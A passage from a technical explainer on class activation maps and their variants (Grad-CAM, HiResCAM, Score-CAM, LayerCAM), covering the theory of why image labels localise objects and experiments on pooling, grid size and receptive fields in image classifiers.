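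They also showed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, without saying which method had produced which map. Five workers compared each pair on size, smoothness and focus on the named object, for a total of 3,750 answers from 42 people. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be smoother or rounder than HiResCAM's in all 20 classes, larger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80% of answers called Grad-CAM more focused and 13% HiResCAM. But for potted plants, 68% of answers called the HiResCAM area larger and 22% the Grad-CAM area. The workers tended to find the less accurate explanation better focused, so a viewer's impression is a poor guide to which map to trust.

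The difference can matter in medicine. In chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for the same prediction by the same network.

### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM

Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per feature map but replaces the plain average of the gradients. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Grad-CAM++* that the average favours patterns that cover a large area. They imagine three feature maps on a grid of 80 positions. The first responds at 15 positions, the second at four and the third at two, and the gradient is 1 wherever there is a response and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If each pattern were a different dog in the same photograph, the two dogs covering fewer positions would almost disappear from the result.

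Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and takes a weighted sum of the rest. In the imagined case, suitable coefficients give all three feature maps a weight of 1. In general, the method calculates the coefficients from second and third derivatives, but its standard form still takes only one backward pass. On PASCAL VOC photographs, with a VGG-16 network, the mean IoU between the highlighted area and the true boxes rose from 0.28 to 0.38 at a threshold of 25%, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 with no threshold.

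This argument does not apply to networks with global average pooling, where the gradient is the same at every position and the size of a pattern has no effect on its Grad-CAM weight. Grad-CAM++ changes the map anyway. If we put the constant gradient $w_k^c/Z$ into its standard formula, the weight of each feature map becomes proportional to

$$\frac{\max(w_k^c,\ 0)}{2 + w_k^c F_k}$$

where $F_k$ is the mean of the feature map. In the dog example, the muzzle unit gets 1/3 and the fur unit 1/5, which raises the fur cells from 25% to 30% of the map's maximum. The formula also removes every feature that counts against the class. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM++ therefore gives up an exact breakdown of the score to solve a problem that the network does not have.

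*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes each weight from a forward pass instead of from gradients. The method enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that keeps the areas where the unit responded, and runs the network on the masked image. The score for the target class determines the weight. This can help with saturation, because a masked image may still produce a high score where the gradient is zero. But the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps, so one explanation takes about 2,048 forward passes, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. Eshghi and colleagues report that ReciproCAM, a later method that masks positions in the feature maps instead of the image, ran 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

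LayerCAM aims to increase resolution by obtaining usable maps from the finer grids of earlier layers and combining them with the map from the last layer. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. In the two-position example, LayerCAM gives (0, 3), the same as HiResCAM after a ReLU. If a second feature map contributed −2 at the second position, HiResCAM would show the net contribution of 1 there, but LayerCAM would still show 3. LayerCAM's values therefore do not generally add up to the class score, even in networks where HiResCAM's do.

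### Which variants researchers use in 2026

Ten years after its publication, Grad-CAM is still the usual starting point. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that methods like it remain the fastest and most convenient for a first check of a network. They find that Score-CAM and similar methods often do better in tests of faithfulness or localisation but need more computation, and that LayerCAM suits tasks that need fine boundaries, such as producing pixel-level labels to train another network. Their review excludes papers that only apply an existing method, so it is better evidence of what researchers develop than of what practitioners use.

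*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared a new method with existing ones, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM had identical IoU scores on ImageNet photographs (38.76%, 23.38% and 10.24% at the three thresholds). The proofs imply this result for ResNets, which were three of the five networks in the study. Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM therefore makes no difference for many common classifiers.

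Averaging the gradients can make a large difference in face recognition, where networks usually flatten the last feature maps instead of pooling them. Zhang and Günther compared Grad-CAM with an element-wise version that does not average the gradients. They added pixels to a blank image in order of their importance in each map and tracked how well the network matched faces. For people wearing glasses, the area under the accuracy curve on their largest network was 77.89% with Grad-CAM and 90.09% with the element-wise version.

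FAME works on the image instead of the feature grid. It alters the image in up to 500 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the class score, and then marks the pixels that changed most. At the lowest threshold, its IoU on ImageNet was 46.09%, compared with 48.81% for FullGrad-CAM, an older method that combines gradients from many layers. FAME also took nearly six times as long as Grad-CAM on pairs of faces.

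The same procedure can show which pixels affect a single position on the feature grid. Zhang and Günther altered images to suppress the responses at one position of a 7 × 7 grid at a time. In a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet-101 depended mainly on the head or an ear, and others on the body and much of the background. In the deeper face networks, positions along the top edge of the grid responded to the centre of the face. These are individual examples, and each alteration is only one way to suppress a response, but they show that enlarging a map can assign evidence to pixels that contributed little to it.

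### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no last convolutional layer. It cuts the photograph into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a patch token. Attention layers then update every token using a weighted combination of all the tokens. Many of these networks add a class token, which does not correspond to any patch, and compute the class scores from it alone.

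Because patch tokens keep their order, they can be arranged in a grid and used in place of feature maps. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives a 14 × 14 grid of tokens, and each position in a token's list of numbers corresponds to one unit. If the network averages its final patch tokens and passes the average directly to a linear layer, the derivation of CAM applies unchanged, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree as before. However, the link between a token and its patch is looser than the link between a feature-map position and its image region in a convolutional network, because attention lets a token draw on the entire image from the first layer.

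In a network that classifies from its class token, the final patch tokens do not affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map made from them would be blank. The gradients have to come from an earlier layer, with at least one attention layer between it and the score.

Eshghi and colleagues describe methods that use the attention weights themselves. TS-CAM combines a map of class evidence from the patch tokens with the class token's attention to each patch. MCTformer trains a separate class token for every class, so that each has its own attention map. Attention weights alone are an unreliable explanation, because a token can receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the prediction.

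Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed a method that starts from the class score and passes it backwards as "relevance" through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them, until it reaches the image patches. The method aims to keep the total relevance constant along the way. It takes the whole network into account, but it needs rules for dividing the relevance at each step. More than one set of rules can keep the total constant, and different rules can give different maps for the same prediction.

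## Why image labels alone can place class evidence on objects

The derivation of the class activation map holds for any weights, even random ones, so it cannot explain why a trained network's map for "dog" tends to peak on the dog. The explanation has to come from training, even though the training labels contain no information about location.

### The same training signal at every position

For one photograph, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The slope of this loss with respect to a class score is $P_c - y_c$, with $y_c$ again 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each grid position contributes $1/Z$ of its map value to the score, so the slope with respect to the map is

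$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_c(x,y)} = \frac{P_c - y_c}{Z}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$ or $y$. In the four-position example, the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.73. If the photograph's label is "dog", the slope for the dog map is −0.27/4, or about −0.07, in every cell. Raising the dog value in the empty bottom-right corner therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as raising it by the same amount at the muzzle.

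The same is true one step further back, at the feature maps:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_c (P_c - y_c)\, w_k^c$$

In each of the four cells, the gradient of the loss is about −0.10 with respect to the muzzle unit's response and about +0.03 with respect to the fur unit's. A stronger muzzle response in any cell would therefore reduce the loss, and a stronger fur response would increase it.

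Global max pooling sends the entire slope, $P_c - y_c$, to the cell with the highest value and none to the others. That cell is where the network already responds most strongly, so the label doesn't supply the location here either.

### How shared filters learn local patterns

Positions start to differ when the signal reaches the filters. If a unit responds at position $(i,j)$, the slope of its response, $\max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\ 0)$, with respect to the filter weights is the input patch $x_{i,j}$ itself. If it does not respond, the slope is zero. One training step on one photograph therefore changes the filter by

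$$\Delta w_k = \eta\, g_k \sum_{\text{active } (i,j)} x_{i,j}, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_c (y_c - P_c)\, w_k^c$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The filter moves towards the sum of the patches it responded to if $g_k$ is positive, and away from that sum if $g_k$ is negative. Positions where it did not respond drop out. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes filter updates in the same way, as linear combinations of the patches that activated the filter.

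It takes many photographs to separate a dog from the carpet it lies on, because in a single photograph, if the unit responds to both, both patches enter the sum. Suppose there are 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of cats, and that early in training the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. Take a unit with a weight of 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" that still responds weakly to almost everything. Apart from the constants $\eta$ and $1/Z$, each dog photograph adds half of every patch to the filter, and each cat photograph subtracts half of every patch.

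| Pattern | Dog photographs with it | Cat photographs with it | Net reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's muzzle | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Grass | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Carpet | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The carpet's gains and losses cancel out, although it appears in half of the dog photographs. The muzzle gains the most because it appears repeatedly in photographs labeled "dog" and never in the others. Grass gains half as much as the muzzle, even though it isn't part of a dog, because the update depends only on how often a pattern appears with each label.

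The network applies the same filter at every position, so a muzzle on the left of one photograph and a muzzle on the right of another both help the filter learn the same pattern. If each position had its own filter, the network would have to learn the muzzle separately at each one, from only the photographs with a muzzle there. Once the shared filter has learned the pattern, it responds wherever the pattern occurs in a new photograph. The labels therefore only have to determine which patterns count towards a class, because the location of the response comes from the photograph.

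This works better when patches from different photographs resemble each other, as small patches do. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* sampled 10 million 3 × 3 patches from CIFAR-10 and found that their variation was much more concentrated in a few directions than that of whole images. *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works* (2018) proves that training a two-layer network on image labels can place patches with similar meanings close together in the network's representation. The proof relies on assumptions about how the images are generated, and the full algorithm builds the network one layer at a time with a clustering step in between, so it does not cover the training of ordinary classifiers.

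### Photographs as bags of patches

Multiple-instance learning is the general theory of learning from labels that apply to groups. Each training example is a "bag" of instances with a single label, and in the classic version a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) gives the example of drug molecules. A molecule can take many shapes, and a test shows whether it binds to a receptor but not which shape was responsible. Similarly, a photograph is a bag of patches, and its label does not identify which patches show the object.

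Choe and colleagues interpret CAM as a patch classifier. In this interpretation, a normalised patch score estimates the probability that the whole image has the label, given that patch. This differs from the probability that the patch shows part of the object, because a patch of lake can make the label "duck" much more likely without containing any duck.

Bayes' rule shows when adding up patch scores is the right thing to do. Take two classes, "duck" and "not duck", and suppose that the patches of an image are independent of each other once the class is known. Then

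$$\log\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{image})}{p(\text{not duck} \mid \text{image})} = \log\frac{p(\text{duck})}{p(\text{not duck})} + \sum_{x,y} \log\frac{p(\text{patch}_{x,y} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{patch}_{x,y} \mid \text{not duck})}$$

The difference between two class scores in CAM has the same form, a constant plus one term for each position. Under these assumptions, the ideal difference map would show, apart from the factor $Z$, the logarithm of how many times more common each patch is in duck images than in other images. A patch equally common in both would get zero, even if it was part of the duck.

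### Why maps favour distinctive parts

Zhou and colleagues' published maps fit this account. They highlight the head for "hen" and "briard" (a breed of dog), the plates for "barbell", and the bell for "bell cote". Many birds have brown feathers, so a patch of them is little help in picking out "hen" from a thousand classes, and training does little to raise that patch's value for "hen".

The slope of the loss is a second reason. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the slope is 0.5 in size. Once the head alone raises the probability to 0.99, the slope is only 0.01, and the photograph reinforces the tail pattern a fiftieth as strongly. Photographs in which the head is hidden still produce a large slope, so the network can learn the tail from them if there are enough.

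This qualifies Zhou and colleagues' argument for average pooling. They reasoned that low values anywhere reduce the mean, so the network benefits from finding all the discriminative parts of an object. The gradient does reward finding every such part, but only while the loss is large. It gives no comparable reward for finding parts that the object shares with other classes, so averaging alone does not lead the network to cover the whole object.

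In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) proved a related result for a two-layer convolutional network that adds up its responses over all patches. Each artificial image in their model has one patch with a feature that indicates the class, one patch with strong noise, and weaker noise elsewhere. Some features are common and others rare, much as a cat's face might appear in more photographs than its tail. With ordinary training, the network learned the common features but not the rare ones. It fitted the training images that had rare features by memorising their noise, which is useless on new images.

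Two changes to the training images helped. Cutout, which blanks out random regions, removed some of the strong noise and let the network learn the rare features, though not the rarest. CutMix, which combines two images and mixes their labels in proportion, let it learn all of them. But Oh and Yun also prove that CutMix makes the network respond almost uniformly to every patch of its training images, including the noise. A broader response may cover more of the object without separating it better from the background. The images in the model are also much simpler than real ones, because each contains only one useful feature. The model therefore shows why a network might miss tails that appear alone, but not how the network divides the evidence between a face and a tail in the same photograph.

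### When the background predicts the class better

Choe and colleagues proved a limit on locating objects from image labels alone. They assumed that every patch shows one of a finite list of cues, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water, and that each cue always belongs either to the object or to the background. They made the task easier by giving the learner the exact probability $p(Y=1 \mid M)$ that an image has the label when a patch shows cue $M$. The learner marks a patch as object if this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$.

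Their lemma states that some threshold marks every patch correctly if and only if

$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{\text{bg}})} \geq 1$$

for every object cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ and every background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$. In other words, no background cue may predict the class better than any part of the object does.

The condition is sufficient because the least predictive object cue then has at least as high a probability as the most predictive background cue, so a threshold between the two separates object from background. Choe and colleagues rule out exact ties by assuming that the probabilities vary continuously. The condition is also necessary. If some threshold marks every patch correctly, all object cues reach it and all background cues fall below it, so no background cue can have a higher probability than an object cue.

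Their example is a duck on a lake. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in ten shows a duck and that the cues cover the following shares of the patches.

| Cue | Share in duck images | Share in other images | Probability of "duck" given the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 10% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Water | 50% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Feet | 2% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| Water, if more of the other images show lakes | 50% | 10% | 0.36 |

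The figure for the feet, for example, comes from

$$p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.69$$

With only the first three rows, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the whole duck and the lake, which mislabels half of the patches in an average duck image. A threshold of 0.8 is much more accurate, mislabeling only the 2% of patches that show feet, but it leaves the duck incomplete. Incomplete objects and highlighted backgrounds can therefore have the same cause, and the threshold determines which appears. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) lists both faults among the main problems with using CAM to outline objects.

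Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with Flickr photographs that contain far more lake than feet. But the ranking also depends on how common each feature is in other images. Water ranks higher because it is 25 times as common in duck images as in other images, while feet are 20 times as common. In the last row, water still covers 25 times as much of the duck images as the feet do, but it is only five times as common in them as in other images. Its probability falls to 0.36, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the entire duck from the lake. Changing the share of duck images in the data would change all the probabilities but not their order.

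To fix this, Choe and colleagues propose collecting more duck images in which the feet are prominent, or adding images of water without ducks. In the example, feet would have to cover more than 2.5% of duck images, or water more than 2.5% of the other images. Neither remedy requires bounding boxes, but someone has to know which background is causing the confusion.

Choe and colleagues conclude that no weakly supervised method can locate the object correctly in such cases, and that some location labels are unavoidable. But the lemma covers only methods that apply a threshold to each patch's probability separately. A method that also uses colour boundaries, as Simonyan and colleagues did in their segmentation step, might separate orange feet from blue water. It would rely on an assumption about what objects look like that the image labels do not provide.

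### When image labels are enough

Doran and Ray proved a positive counterpart. In terms of images, they assume that patches of the object never appear in images without the label, and that every kind of background patch has at least a fraction $\gamma > 0$ of its occurrences in such images. The first assumption gives every object cue a probability of exactly 1, and the second keeps every background cue at or below $1 - \gamma$. A threshold between the two then marks every patch correctly, which satisfies the lemma's condition.

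The duck example breaks the first assumption because other birds have similar feet. If a patch of duck's foot appeared only in duck images, its probability would be 1, and water's could not be higher. The lemma's bad case therefore requires both a part that the object shares with something else and a background that closely accompanies the class.

Doran and Ray illustrate the second assumption with a spoon. If every photograph of a spoon also shows a fork, and forks never appear without spoons, image labels cannot reveal which of the two "spoon" refers to. This is a more fundamental limit than the lemma, because the images and labels would be identical if the word meant "fork", so no method could find the answer without additional information. A few photographs of forks alone would show which object the word means, but the total number of examples needed may be large. Doran and Ray's upper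 bound on that number grows slightly faster than $1/\gamma$, so it rises more than tenfold if forks appear without spoons in 1% of cases instead of 10%.

Their theorem shows that the labels can contain enough information, but not that CAM extracts it. Its proof uses a learner that rejects every patch from the negative images and accepts as many patches from the positive ones as that restriction allows. CAM instead fits the label of the whole image, and Doran and Ray warn that a patch classifier trained to label bags may not label instances well. In the spoon example, a network could classify every photograph correctly by looking only at the forks. Labelling bags is easier in some respects, since Sabato and Tishby (2011) proved in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* that the number of bags needed to learn to do so grows only with a power of the logarithm of the bag size.

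*ProtoPur* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several classes, using microscope slides of tumours. Each slide is labelled with its cancer subtype, but many patches show tissue that several subtypes share. Under the paper's definition, a patch should get a subtype's label only if its pattern occurs in that subtype alone. All other patches go into a separate category, even if they show diseased tissue.

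Their method groups similar patches from all the slides and, for each subtype, selects the groups that come almost entirely from slides of that subtype. The main assumption resembles Doran and Ray's. Among the selected patches, those that are not specific to subtype $c$ must come from slides of other subtypes with a probability of at least $\gamma_c$. Apart from sampling error, this gives

$$\text{share of wrongly selected patches} \leq \frac{\text{share of selected patches from other subtypes' slides}}{\gamma_c}$$

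If 2% of the patches selected for a subtype come from other subtypes' slides and $\gamma_c$ is 0.2, at most 10% of the selection is wrong. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.02, the bound is 100%, which is useless. Users have to assume a value for $\gamma_c$ because it depends on which patches are truly specific, and this can't be determined from the slide labels.

On the duck images, the method would still rank water above feet, with purity scores of 0.96 and 0.95. Purity compares how often a pattern occurs in each class. By Shu and colleagues' definition, neither should be labeled "duck", since both also occur in other images. They avoid the impossible case by asking which patches are specific to a class instead of which belong to an object. Class specificity can be determined from image labels under weaker conditions, and it is closer to what a class activation map measures.

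### Patches that depend on each other

These results treat patches as separate pieces of evidence, but neighbouring patches in a photograph are rarely independent. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024), Jang and Kwon proved that methods that score each instance and then combine the scores, as CAM does, can learn to classify instances if the instances are independent. In the general case, where they may not be, this guarantee fails unless the method also learns how much weight to give each instance's score. It also fails if information from outside an instance affects its score in a way that the instance's own features could not reproduce.

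Experiments with bags of handwritten digits used macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections into a score between 0 and 1 and averages it over the classes. TransMIL, which mixes information between the digits in a bag, reached 0.85 on bags but only 0.22 on individual digits. A method that scored the digits separately and then weighted the scores did worse on bags, at 0.79, but much better on individual digits, at 0.64.

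Jang and Kwon's theory is difficult to apply to object localisation. As Shu and colleagues point out, Jang and Kwon judge the prediction for an instance against the label of its bag, so a classifier that called a patch of water in a duck image "duck" would be counted as correct.

Dependence between patches does not always make the map worse. Suppose that on a 14 × 14 grid a lake always fills 98 positions and a pair of feet always fills four, and that the whole lake and the pair of feet are equally strong evidence for a duck. Because the 98 water patches always appear together, they amount to one piece of evidence. A network with accurate probabilities would have to spread that evidence over 98 positions, so its average value per position would be about 25 times lower for the lake than for the feet. The map would then peak on the feet even if a single water patch predicted "duck" better than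 a single foot patch. The lemma would still hold for the patch probabilities, but the trained map would no longer rank patches by them.

Some classes do not fit the patch model. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) gives the example of "beach", which requires both water and sand, so a segment showing only one of them cannot have the label. Adding up separate patch scores cannot fully capture this requirement, because a large enough area of water could make up for the absence of sand. A deep network can capture it if a unit's receptive field covers both.

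But large receptive fields weaken the explanation of why the evidence falls on the object. If the receptive field of the cell in the empty corner of the dog photograph also includes the muzzle, the network could put the dog's entire score in that corner. The class score and the loss would be the same as if the score were at the muzzle, and the gradient with respect to the map would still be equal in every cell. The shared filters make a response near the pattern likely, but the labels do not require it.

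## Experiments that change pooling, resolution or receptive field

Since image labels alone don't force the evidence onto the object, some of the localisation must come from the network's design. To find out how much, researchers changed the pooling layer, the size of the last grid or the receptive field, and also examined untrained networks. Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2021 and used classifiers that are now old.

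### Average and max pooling on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues expected average pooling to produce more complete maps, because it rewards the network for responding to every distinctive part of an object, whereas max pooling rewards only the strongest response. They tested this with two versions of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, that differed in the pooling layer. The table also includes the original GoogLeNet, which averages over a coarser grid. The last column is the share of correct localisations divided by the share of correct classifications, which removes most of the effect of classification mistakes.

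| Network | Grid | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error | Correct box, given a correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet-GAP (average) | 14 × 14 | 13.2% | 43.00% | 65.7% |
| GoogLeNet-GMP (max) | 14 × 14 | 13.9% | 45.26% | 63.6% |
| Original GoogLeNet (average) | 7 × 7 | 11.3% | 49.34% | 57.1% |

Average pooling did better by 2.26 points, and about two points remain after accounting for the difference in classification accuracy. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the choice of photographs is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences between training runs might explain it, but Zhou and colleagues gave only one figure for each version, so the size of those differences is unknown. The rule for drawing boxes might also contribute. If max pooling produces sharper peaks, a threshold of 20% of the maximum gives smaller boxes, and a lower threshold might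 have closed the gap. The result supports a small advantage for average pooling in this network, but it doesn't show that max pooling confines a network to one part of the object, since the boxes from max pooling passed almost as often as those from average pooling.

The gap may have been so small because Zhou and colleagues pooled each unit's feature map before applying the class weights. Averaging before or after applying the weights gives the same score, but taking the maximum does not. In the four-position dog example, the maxima are 4 for the muzzle unit and 2 for the fur unit, so the dog score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and both patterns contribute. If the network applies the weights first and then takes the maximum of the dog map, the score is 4 and only the muzzle counts. Finding several parts therefore still raised the score with max pooling in the GoogLeNet test, provided that different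 units detected them.

### Max pooling as a search for one point

In their 2015 paper, Oquab and colleagues computed class scores for many overlapping windows of a photograph, then took the maximum for each class. Training raises the score of the highest-scoring window if the photograph has that label and lowers it if it does not.

The chosen window may miss the object, especially early in training. Oquab and colleagues argued that these mistakes do limited harm because they vary from one photograph to the next. Over 4,200 training steps, their maps for "motorbike" gradually came to highlight the motorbikes, sooner for typical-looking ones.

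The test checked whether the highest point of a map fell inside a true box for the class, with a tolerance of 18 pixels. The network scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 74.5 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and 41.2 on COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes and more cluttered scenes. This measure ranks predictions by confidence, penalises both missed objects and false detections, and has a maximum of 100. Keeping the same class scores but always pointing at the centre of the photograph gave 50.9 on VOC and 19.1 on COCO.

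To measure how much location labels help, Oquab and colleagues retrained the same network, using the true locations to restrict the maximum to the object's area. The score fell slightly on VOC, to 72.3, and rose slightly on COCO, to 42.9, so image labels were nearly as useful as location labels for pointing at an object. The location labels helped mainly with small objects such as frisbees and tennis rackets, whose presence a network can often guess from the scene.

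However, most of the network's layers had already learned their features from ImageNet and stayed fixed. Many ImageNet photographs show one large object near the centre, much like a crop around a bounding box. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels on cluttered scenes would have been enough from the start.

The network did much worse at finding an object's extent. When Oquab and colleagues used its scores to choose among candidate boxes from a separate method, the mAP was 11.74 at an IoU of 0.5 and 43.54 at 0.1. They suggested that the network responded mainly to distinctive parts, such as an aeroplane's propeller, and that training without a search over object sizes may have contributed to the poor result.

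A classifier can locate objects without global pooling. In *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps*, Bency, Kwon and colleagues (2016) kept the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. They cropped the last feature maps, stretched each crop back to the full grid, and passed it through those layers to find the crop with the highest class score. They then repeated the search within the best crops. On Oquab and colleagues' VOC test, this method scored 77.1 with AlexNet and 79.7 with VGG-16. The feature maps evidently still contained usable position information, even though the layers above them discarded the grid. But the search took about 2.6 seconds per photograph.

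### Pooling rules between the average and the maximum

Gudi, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2017), in *Object Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization*, compared average pooling, max pooling and a compromise called SPAM, applying each to the class map after the weights had been applied. SPAM averages the map within windows of four sizes: one cell, 2 × 2 cells, 5 × 5 cells and the whole grid. It keeps the highest average at each size, then averages the four results. On a 14 × 14 grid, if all four chosen windows contain the peak, the peak receives about 32% of the gradient and a distant cell about 0.1%. Max pooling gives the peak 100%, and average pooling gives every cell 0.5%.

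The first test used images of handwritten digits, each placed at random on a blank background. The network had to decide whether the digit was a 3. The next test used VOC photographs and a VGG-16 network. All figures are mAP, and a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

| Test | Average | Max | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, point inside the box | 82.3 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| Digits, box | 79.1 | 69.5 | 95.8 |
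| VOC 2007 photographs, box | 15.6 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| VOC 2012 photographs, box | 19.3 | 22.6 | 25.4 |

The results on digits fit Zhou and colleagues' argument, since max pooling was better at pointing to the objects and average pooling at showing their extent. In the photographs, max pooling was better at showing extent too. Gudi and colleagues found that maps from average pooling spread well beyond the objects, while those from max pooling stayed inside but covered only part of them. Averaging encourages a broader response. A blank background like the digits' has nothing misleading to include, but in a real photograph the response can include the surroundings, as it did the lake in the duck example.

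It is unclear why max pooling did better than average pooling here but worse on ImageNet. VOC photographs often contain several objects, and mAP penalises a method for missing any of them. Gudi and colleagues also pooled after applying the class weights, and they drew boxes by projecting the receptive fields of active cells back onto the photograph. Any of these differences could matter, so there is no general rule that average pooling finds the extent of objects better.

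Other researchers made the compromise adjustable. Log-sum-exp pooling, which Sun and colleagues used for localisation, controls it with a single number $r$:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{r}\log\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\exp\left(r\,M_c(x,y)\right)\right)$$

The result approaches the average as $r$ approaches zero and the maximum as $r$ grows. For the dog map, with values of 4, 1, 1 and 0, setting $r = 1$ gives a score of about 2.7, and the muzzle cell receives 89% of the gradient, compared with 25% under averaging. Durand and colleagues instead selected several of the highest- and lowest-scoring regions.

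Qiu (2018), in *Global Weighted Average Pooling Bridges Pixel-level Localization and Image-level Classification*, objected that these rules need manual settings, and instead let the network learn how much each position should count. The network computes the weights by passing a score for each position through a sigmoid and then an exponential. The sigmoid keeps the score between 0 and 1, so the exponential lies between 1 and about 2.7. This means no position can count more than about 2.7 times as much as another, which keeps the rule fairly close to plain averaging.

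Qiu used the same shortened GoogLeNet as Zhou and colleagues and drew boxes from the learned weights. Top-1 localisation error fell from Zhou and colleagues' 56.40% with average pooling to 54.99%, but top-1 classification error also fell, from 35.0% to 31.8%. These figures imply that, among correctly classified photographs, the box was right for 66.0% with learned weights and 67.1% with average pooling, so the improvement on ImageNet came from better classification.

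### Finer grids

Moving from a 7 × 7 to a 14 × 14 grid made a larger difference than changing the pooling. GoogLeNet's top-5 localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, although it classified images less accurately. When the class was correct, the share of correct boxes rose from 57.1% to 65.7%.

A finer grid should improve the boxes somewhat because its cells are smaller. For example, a square object might be 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph, with each side of the predicted box half a grid cell too far out. On a 7 × 7 grid, half a cell is 16 pixels, so the box is 96 pixels wide and fails with an IoU of 0.44. On a 14 × 14 grid, the box is 80 pixels wide and passes with an IoU of 0.64.

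To obtain the finer grid, Zhou and colleagues removed the last pooling step within the network and all the convolutional layers after it, then added a new 3 × 3 layer with 1,024 units. These changes also made the receptive fields smaller, which could make the maps more precise even without a finer grid.

The loss of later layers can outweigh the benefit of a finer grid. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up all the feature maps of a trained ResNet-50, without class weights, and located the object in the area above the mean. Removing the network's last stage enlarged the grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, but the share of correct boxes fell from 51.9% to 49.9% on ImageNet and from 44.8% to 39.2% on photographs of birds. These maps are not class activation maps, so the result doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues'.

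A cleaner test would keep all the layers but stop one of them from shrinking the grid. Spacing out the weights in the later filters would then keep the receptive fields about the same size.

### Classifying from small patches

In an ordinary deep network, receptive fields are so large that a cell over an empty corner can respond to a dog elsewhere in the photograph. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, largely prevented this by limiting each cell's receptive field to a small patch of the image. Their BagNets, which are variants of ResNet-50, combine evidence from these patches and ignore how the patches are arranged.

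Replacing many of a network's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover one grid position at a time, keeps its receptive fields small. If the network then scores each patch for every class and averages the scores, the class map has the same form as in CAM, but each value depends only on a known, small area of the photograph.

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, the network's five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, its accuracy was similar to AlexNet's. Zhou and colleagues measured top-five accuracy of 80.5% for AlexNet, 86.8% for GoogLeNet-GAP and 88.6% for VGG.

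Adding up local evidence is therefore enough to classify ImageNet images about as well as the networks Zhou and colleagues used. The classifier doesn't need the position of a dog's head relative to its legs, or the dog's whole outline. This makes the patch interpretation of CAM more plausible, because a classifier that works this way performs well in practice.

The useful patches need not lie on the object. A small patch of water can be evidence for a duck, and restricting the receptive field only ensures that this evidence is attributed to the water. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets resembled VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 in their errors, their sensitivity to features and the interactions between image parts. They concluded that deep networks had improved on older patch-based classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning, not a different strategy. This is only indirect evidence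 that ordinary networks work like BagNets, since two networks can behave alike while computing their answers differently.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Cao and Wu also applied their summed maps to networks with random weights. For ImageNet, they counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5, regardless of the predicted class. The figures for untrained networks are averages over three sets of random weights.

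| ResNet-50 map | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained | Birds, trained | Birds, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all feature maps | 51.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| Class activation map | 52.9% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 26.0% |

A box around the entire photograph was correct for 38.8% of ImageNet photographs and 19.1% of bird photographs. The untrained network's summed map did much better and came close to the trained network's.

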